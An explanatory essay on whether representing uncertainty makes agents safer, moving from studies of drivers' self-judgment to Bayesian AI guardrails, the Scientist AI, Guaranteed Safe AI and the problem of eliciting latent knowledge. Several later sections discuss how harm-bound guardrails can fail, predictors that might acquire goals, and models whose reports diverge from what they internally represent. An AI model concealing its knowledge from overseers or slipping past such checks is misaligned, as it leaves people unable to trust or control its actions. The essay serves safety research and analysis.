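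*Metacognitive judgements of perceptual-motor steering performance* (Mole, Jersakova and colleagues, 2018) measured how accurately people judge their own steering. In a simulator, 64 people steered round bends and tried to stay in a marked strip 0.3 or 0.5 m wide, at 12 or 18 m/s. After each bend they estimated what percentage of the time they had been inside the strip. Their estimates fell as the task became harder, but matched their actual performance only to a limited degree. They relied partly on what they had seen themselves do and partly on general cues such as speed, which they often weighted wrongly. A beep whenever the car entered or left the strip improved their judgment.

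Mole and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which drivers judged their performance fairly well on a concrete measure, the number of traffic cones they had hit. They also point out that people correct some movements without noticing. The system that controls the hands may therefore have a good estimate of its own variability, as the grip experiments suggest, even when the driver's conscious opinion is wrong. But drivers decide consciously whether to overtake or to set out on an icy night, and the unconscious estimate doesn't help them with those decisions.

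Training can make the conscious estimate worse. In *Young Drivers' Overestimation of Their Own Skill*, Gregersen (1996) had one group of learners practise braking and avoiding obstacles on a slippery surface, while another group's training aimed to show them how limited their skill was. Afterwards the first group rated their skill more highly than the second, although both performed equally well. In terms of the bend example, practice had narrowed the learners' distribution without making it more accurate.

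Drivers are also poor at judging grip. Heinijoki (1994) asked drivers on Finnish winter roads to place the surface in one of four classes, from good grip to slippery. Wallman and Åström (2001) report in *Friction Measurement Methods and the Correlation Between Road Friction and Traffic Safety* that fewer than 30% of the answers matched the measured friction, and that more than a quarter were wrong by two or three classes. A driver who picked a class at random would be right 25% of the time. The drivers gave only their best guesses, and nobody seems to have asked how sure they felt, so they may have known how unreliable their answers were.

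### Twenty hours of practice

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine that learns by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to discover that a car skids when it takes a bend too fast. He attributes the difference to the world model people already have. A teenager knows that fast-moving things are hard to turn and that wet surfaces are slippery, and so can foresee the skid without experiencing it.

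LeCun's number is on the low side. According to Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the average learner there has about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, and many American states require 40 or 50 hours of supervised driving. LeCun's main point still holds, because even 70 hours is very little compared with the experience that most learning programs need.

But passing a test does not make someone a safe driver. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Both youth and inexperience contribute to this. *Changes in Collision Rates Among Novice Drivers During the First Months of Driving* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) found that the crash rate of new drivers in Nova Scotia fell by about two fifths between their first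 month and their seventh, which is too large a drop to be explained by their being six months older. New drivers are still learning a great deal after they get their licence, and some of them learn through crashes.

Learners who still have a supervisor beside them rarely crash. The supervisor plays the same role as the shield in the robot experiments. The learner also practises on roads designed to tolerate small errors, among drivers who make allowances for learners. The 20 hours are therefore not an example of safe exploration by a learner who relies only on a world model.

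Fast learning also doesn't show what kind of world model the teenager has. A teenager with only a single best guess about the world would also learn quickly after 16 years of walking, cycling and sitting in cars. Crash records are more informative about how that knowledge fails. *Prevalence of Teen Driver Errors Leading to Serious Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Curry, Hafetz and colleagues, 2011) examines about 800 serious crashes. Going too fast for the conditions, failing to look properly and being distracted each made up about a fifth of the teenagers' critical errors. A driver who goes too fast for the conditions may have overestimated the grip, may have estimated it fairly but left no margin for being wrong, or may have known the risk and enjoyed it. Representing uncertainty would help only in the second case, and we can't tell from the records how common that is.

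### Road drivers and race drivers

Most drivers avoid having to estimate grip by using little of it. If a driver never corners harder than 3 m/s², they use 38% of the 7.8 m/s² that the tyres can deliver on a dry road with a grip of 0.8, and 56% of what is available on a wet road with a grip of 0.55. Both are safe, so the driver doesn't need to know which road they are on. On ice with a grip of 0.2, though, the tyres can deliver only 2 m/s², and the car slides without warning. A fixed limit on cornering is usually enough for people, except in conditions like these, which few of them have practised.

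A race driver can't keep such a margin, because a competitive car has to stay close to the limit for most of a lap, and the limit moves as the tyres warm up and wear and as the track dries. *Insights into Vehicle Trajectories at the Handling Limits* (Kegelman, Harbott and Gerdes, 2017) analyses recordings of professional drivers in vintage race cars. The drivers' paths varied least from lap to lap in places such as tight bends. Two professionals had similar lap times with different driving styles, so the drivers do not all converge on one ideal solution.

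Such consistency fits an accurate point estimate with fast feedback, which is also how Spielberg and colleagues' automated car drove near its limit. But race drivers reach that accuracy by experiment. On successive laps they brake a little later or turn in a little faster until the tyres begin to slide, and they do it where there is room to recover. This probing is hard to explain unless drivers know in some form that the limit is uncertain and that finding it is worth the time. They may know it only as a rule that an instructor taught them, such as to build up speed gradually on a new track. A driver could follow that rule on every track without estimating how uncertain the grip is on the current one. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving race drivers a grip measurement before their first lap and varying how accurate they believe it is. Drivers who represent their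 uncertainty should build up speed faster when they trust the measurement more, even if the measured grip is the same.

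## Would Bayesian world models make more general AI systems safer?

A driver has to judge a handful of quantities, such as grip and distance, and can name most of them in advance. People want more general AI systems to write software, run experiments and manage organisations, but nobody can list everything such a system might be wrong about. Some researchers think these systems will be safe only if they weigh many possible accounts of the world. Others think this would add little and that the hard problem is a different one. Many capable systems have no explicit world model, so a general agent may not need one.

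### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a general agent needs a world model under certain conditions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

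Anyone who watches such an agent choose between goals can work out the transition probabilities. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. An experimenter has the agent press the button ten times and offers it two goals: have the door open at most k times, or have it open more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The door opens at most twice with probability 38% and at most three times with probability 65%, so a good agent chooses the second goal when k = 2 and the first when k = 3. This switch shows that the probability is about 0.3, whether or not the agent ever calculated it.

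For a transition with probability p, the error in the recovered estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. But for a transition with probability 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is 0.015, larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not have to learn rare transitions. This matters for safety because the theorem allows an agent to treat a 1% hazard as impossible.

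A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals all end immediately after its first action can be optimal without having learned any transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the first theorem's condition, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half.

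None of this requires the agent to represent uncertainty about its model. The method recovers a single transition function, in which the 0.3 is a property of the door rather than a measure of the agent's uncertainty about it. An agent with one accurate point estimate meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes that the agent already succeeds in an unchanging environment, and such an agent has little left to be uncertain about. The case for distributions applies to agents that are still learning or that encounter something new.

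### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the main danger comes from combining an understanding of the world with goals that nobody chose. He and his colleagues proposed an alternative, the "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would generate theories to explain data, then weigh those theories to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

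In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio's basic reason for keeping many theories is that confidently wrong predictions about harm are too dangerous to accept from a superintelligent AI. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts a catastrophe, a system that keeps a single theory may keep the wrong one.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, describes training a neural network to approximate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language, given some context and all the training data. Since much of what people write is false, the designers would first rewrite the data. A proven theorem would stay as a plain statement, but a web page's claim that a chemical is harmless would become "a web page claims that this chemical is harmless". The network would then have to model why someone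 made the claim, which might be because it is true or because they sell the chemical. A user could later ask about the plain statement and get the network's estimate of its probability, not an imitation of what a person would write.

Such a system can serve as a guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough.

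A predictor could still acquire something like a goal if training rewarded it for the effects of its predictions. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can make people withdraw their money, and if the withdrawals cause the bank to fail, the forecast looks accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes how the current design separates a Predictor, whose training signal never depends on such effects, from a Scaffold, which decides what to deploy. The Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an outside intervention and estimates what would follow.

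Bengio also argues that training is unlikely to produce an agent by accident, because predictors that pursue goals make up a tiny fraction of all possible predictors. He compares this with Go, where a random player wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, if about one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 such moves. But training does find strong Go programs, because it rewards winning. Bengio's argument therefore holds only if the restrictions on training ensure that nothing in it favours pursuing goals.

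### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out how a guardrail could use many theories. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the experts' predictions could hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts, but the highest predicted probability of harm is always at least as high as the correct theory's. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail's rule also depends on their posterior probabilities.

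Let w(τ) be the posterior probability of theory τ, and h(τ) the probability of harm from the proposed action if τ is true. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ) and uses h(τ̃) as its estimate of the risk. Call the true theory τ*. Since τ̃ has the largest product,

w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*).

Dividing both sides by w(τ*) gives

h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃) × w(τ̃) / w(τ*).

With enough independent observations, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so the ratio is at most 1 and the true risk is at most h(τ̃).

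Suppose an AI agent proposes to install an update on a hospital's computers, and the hospital tolerates a 5% risk of harm. There are three theories about what the update will do:

| Theory | Probability of harm | Early weight | Early product | Later weight | Later product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.0018 | 0.98 | 0.0020 |
| B | 5% | 0.08 | 0.0040 | 0.0198 | 0.0010 |
| C | 90% | 0.02 | 0.0180 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

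At first, the estimated risk is 0.2% under the most probable theory and 2.4% averaged over all three, so either estimate would allow the update. The cautious rule selects theory C, under which the risk is 90%, and blocks the update. After more evidence, theory A has the largest product, so the rule estimates the risk at 0.2% and allows the update.

If theory B is true, that last estimate is 25 times too low. The theorem guarantees that such underestimates will eventually stop, but the guardrail has no way to detect when it has enough data.

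Another bound applies at any time, even if the observations depend on one another. Under Bayes' rule, the true theory's weight never falls below ε times its prior probability, with probability at least 1 − ε. If the three theories started out equally probable and ε is 5%, that minimum is 1/60. The true risk is then at most 60 times the largest product, so the bound is 12% for the later weights. This covers theory B, but the guardrail now has to block the update again. If there were a thousand equally probable theories at the start, the multiplier would be 20,000, and the bound would usually be useless. Bengio and colleagues say that tighter bounds are generally less likely to hold.

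Both bounds need the true theory to be among the candidates. If the road were wet, neither would give any guarantee to the driver who considered only dry and icy roads.

The first bound also needs theories that predict different observations. Suppose two theories predict identical observations but assign different probabilities to an unobserved harm. One has a weight of 0.9 and gives the harm a probability of 1%, while the other has a weight of 0.1 and gives it a probability of 8%. The first has the larger product of weight and harm probability, and no further data will change the weights, so the rule will always estimate the risk at 1%, even if the second theory is true.

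### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Marcus Hutter had earlier applied a similar idea to a reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent collects its most probable world models until their total weight exceeds a chosen level, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the early weights from the hospital example, the agent would include only theories A and B at a level of 95%, and would add theory C at 99%.

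Such an agent has little reason to explore, so it can hand over control at any step to a mentor, a person or policy that the designers trust. The mentor's role is similar to that of the person a robot could ask about lava in the reward-design example. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing kinds of events that have never happened before. In the long run, it also performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. But the proof applies to an idealised agent, and a mentor might not keep up with a system that makes thousands of decisions a minute.

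### Why use a set of distributions?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model can be a distribution over theories, or a set of distributions.

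Using a single distribution means choosing an exact value for every probability, including those for which nobody has good evidence. In the bend example, the driver gave ice a probability of 0.1. Suppose the weather records support only a range from 0.05 to 0.3, and the driver's risk limit is 5%. At 12.5 m/s the car hits the obstacle only if there is ice and the obstacle is near, so the risk is 0.2 times the probability of ice, or between 1% and 6%. A driver who treats every value in the range as equally probable gets an average risk of 3.5% and accepts that speed. A driver who keeps the whole range must meet the limit for every value in it, and so slows down to 9.9 m/s.

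*Infra-Bayesianism*, the theory that Dalrymple favours, extends Bayesian updating to such sets. It is meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their models to describe exactly. A set can represent what is known about one part of the world and leave the rest open. The truth has to lie within the set, but it doesn't have to match any distribution the designer wrote down. The designer still has to decide how wide the set should be, as with the bounds in worst-case control.

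### Does the Bayesian part add anything?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* led to a long argument in the comments on the forum LessWrong. Joar Skalse, a co-author, defended the proposal against a critic who was very probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The critic's first comment refers to an earlier critique of Bengio's programme. The writer of that critique mentions having worked on detecting tampered measurements, and Greenblatt's profile lists such work.

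Skalse mainly argued that a Bayesian system should cope better with unfamiliar situations, because ordinary machine learning keeps only one hypothesis at a time. In one of his examples, an agent trained to collect coins learned to go right instead. Both "collect the coin" and "go right" fitted the training data. A system that kept both hypotheses could notice that they imply different actions when the coin is on the left.

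The critic replied that this depends entirely on the prior. If the prior is the one implicit in a neural network, the posterior will resemble an ensemble of trained networks, many of which will have learned to go right. If some other prior is better, designers could adjust ordinary training to favour the same solutions. Skalse agreed that a Bayesian learner with a network's prior should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. But he thought reaching that limit might require a huge number of networks, and that small ensembles don't help much in practice.

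In the hospital example, five random draws from the early posterior have a 90% chance of missing theory C, which has a weight of 2%. It takes 149 draws to include it with 95% probability. An explicit posterior would list theory C from the start, but this helps only if the posterior gives the dangerous theory a noticeable weight, and a network's implicit prior may not. The measured failures of ensembles in unfamiliar places support Skalse's complaint about current networks, but they also support the critic's doubt that a posterior under the same prior would do better.

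The critic also asked, "If we're conservative over a million models, how will we ever do anything?" Skalse answered that a person can be nearly certain of a partial claim while doubting every complete model. If someone picks a building at random, the probability of any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

That answer works if the guardrail averages over its theories, but not if it searches for the most dangerous plausible theory. If one of a million equally probable theories predicts certain harm and the rest predict harm with probability 0.01%, the average risk is still about 0.01%. The cautious rule of Bengio and colleagues selects the one theory that predicts certain harm and puts the risk at 100%. If the designer merges the other 999,999 theories into one because they predict the same risk, the same rule gives 0.01%.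 The result depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. Averaging avoids this problem but gives up the guarantee.

They also disagreed about how much knowledge a world model would need. The critic gave the example of code with an undiscovered security hole. A model that can't distinguish such code from safe code assigns both the same risk, so a cautious user could never run any code. Distinguishing them might require a model nearly as intelligent as the AI system being tested.

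Skalse replied that the model has to predict only what matters for the safety specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the earth's climate. It is also much easier to learn the rules of chess than to play well. A network that had learned the rules accurately could help prove that a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The operators could switch the program off if a prediction about the rules turned out wrong. The critic accepted that such checks are useful where conventional tools already allow them, but doubted that they would extend much further, because a safety-relevant quantity can depend on almost anything in the world.

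The two sides ended closer than their opening comments suggest. Skalse said he had been very sceptical of Bayesian methods until he talked with Bengio, and that he wasn't claiming they would solve the problem in practice. He listed possible advantages, such as more efficient approximation of the posterior, easier proofs and a prior that people can understand, but called them speculative until someone has a concrete algorithm. The critic agreed that an ensemble of interpretable predictors that performed as well as the best models would be very useful, but thought all of the benefit would come from the interpretability. A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, attributes some objections to misunderstandings and others to real disagreement and a lack of evidence.

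### Does a theory imply harm?

The critic's main objection would apply even to a perfect posterior. Suppose a network predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. A thief plans to put a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. The network may predict the image correctly because it has an internal representation of the theft, but people looking at the prediction see only a picture of a diamond. Using a million such networks would be no safer than using one if nobody could tell which predicted a theft. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

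A network trained to answer "Is the diamond still there?" in cases where people can check could learn to report what a well-informed person would believe instead of what it believes itself, because the two answers usually match in those cases. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. Developers can't reward honesty directly if they can't interpret the system well enough to see its beliefs. They can reward true answers, but the paper shows that this guarantees honesty only under certain conditions.

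Skalse accepted that anyone who trains a network on raw observations and then tries to extract its knowledge of harm would probably have to solve ELK, and he wasn't optimistic about that. He suggested training a model to predict the harm-related quantities directly, or building the world model by hand with the help of language models. He admitted that people might not trust the trained model much without a mathematical guarantee about how it generalises.

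Bengio has offered a partial answer, the Scientist AI, which would respond to each statement with "true", "false" or "unknown". Its designers would train it only on statements whose truth they are sure of. He argues that, at worst, its answers would omit some of its knowledge, but the confident ones would be reliable. Future harm is uncertain, so the user asks whether the posterior probability of harm is below 1%. The data and the prior determine the answer, even if nobody can observe the harm itself. The guardrail blocks the action unless the response is "true". Bengio says that this doesn't solve ELK but is sufficient for safety.

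Bengio's argument holds in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and it assumes that words keep their meaning when the system moves from statements people can check to ones they can't. When an audience member asked what might prove hardest, he named this possible drift in meaning. He thinks it shouldn't happen but can't completely rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the system's use of words with that of an ordinary language model.

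A system can also report the posterior correctly and still be wrong about the world. After two brake tests on the wet road, the same driver would honestly and correctly say that the posterior probability of a dry road was above 99%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI by a team led by Bengio, also uses the posterior as the target, so the safety of the Predictor's answers still depends on the prior. The paper does note that good average calibration isn't enough, because false alarms and missed dangers need separate attention.

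### What has anyone built?

No published work seems to have tested any of these designs on a large general AI system. According to Bengio, the experiments with the harm bound used toy settings where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The Alignment Forum post on *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* concedes the likely objection that the difficult part is getting a Bayesian oracle in the first place. It describes the aim as a safety case that includes proofs, not a formal proof of safety.

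The most recent work is also theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents that summer's safety argument as a mathematical framework. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects approximations of the posterior to improve as computing power grows, so a guardrail could become safer as AI systems become more powerful. But for a network that answers questions in ordinary language, nobody can calculate the exact posterior to check how close the approximation is.
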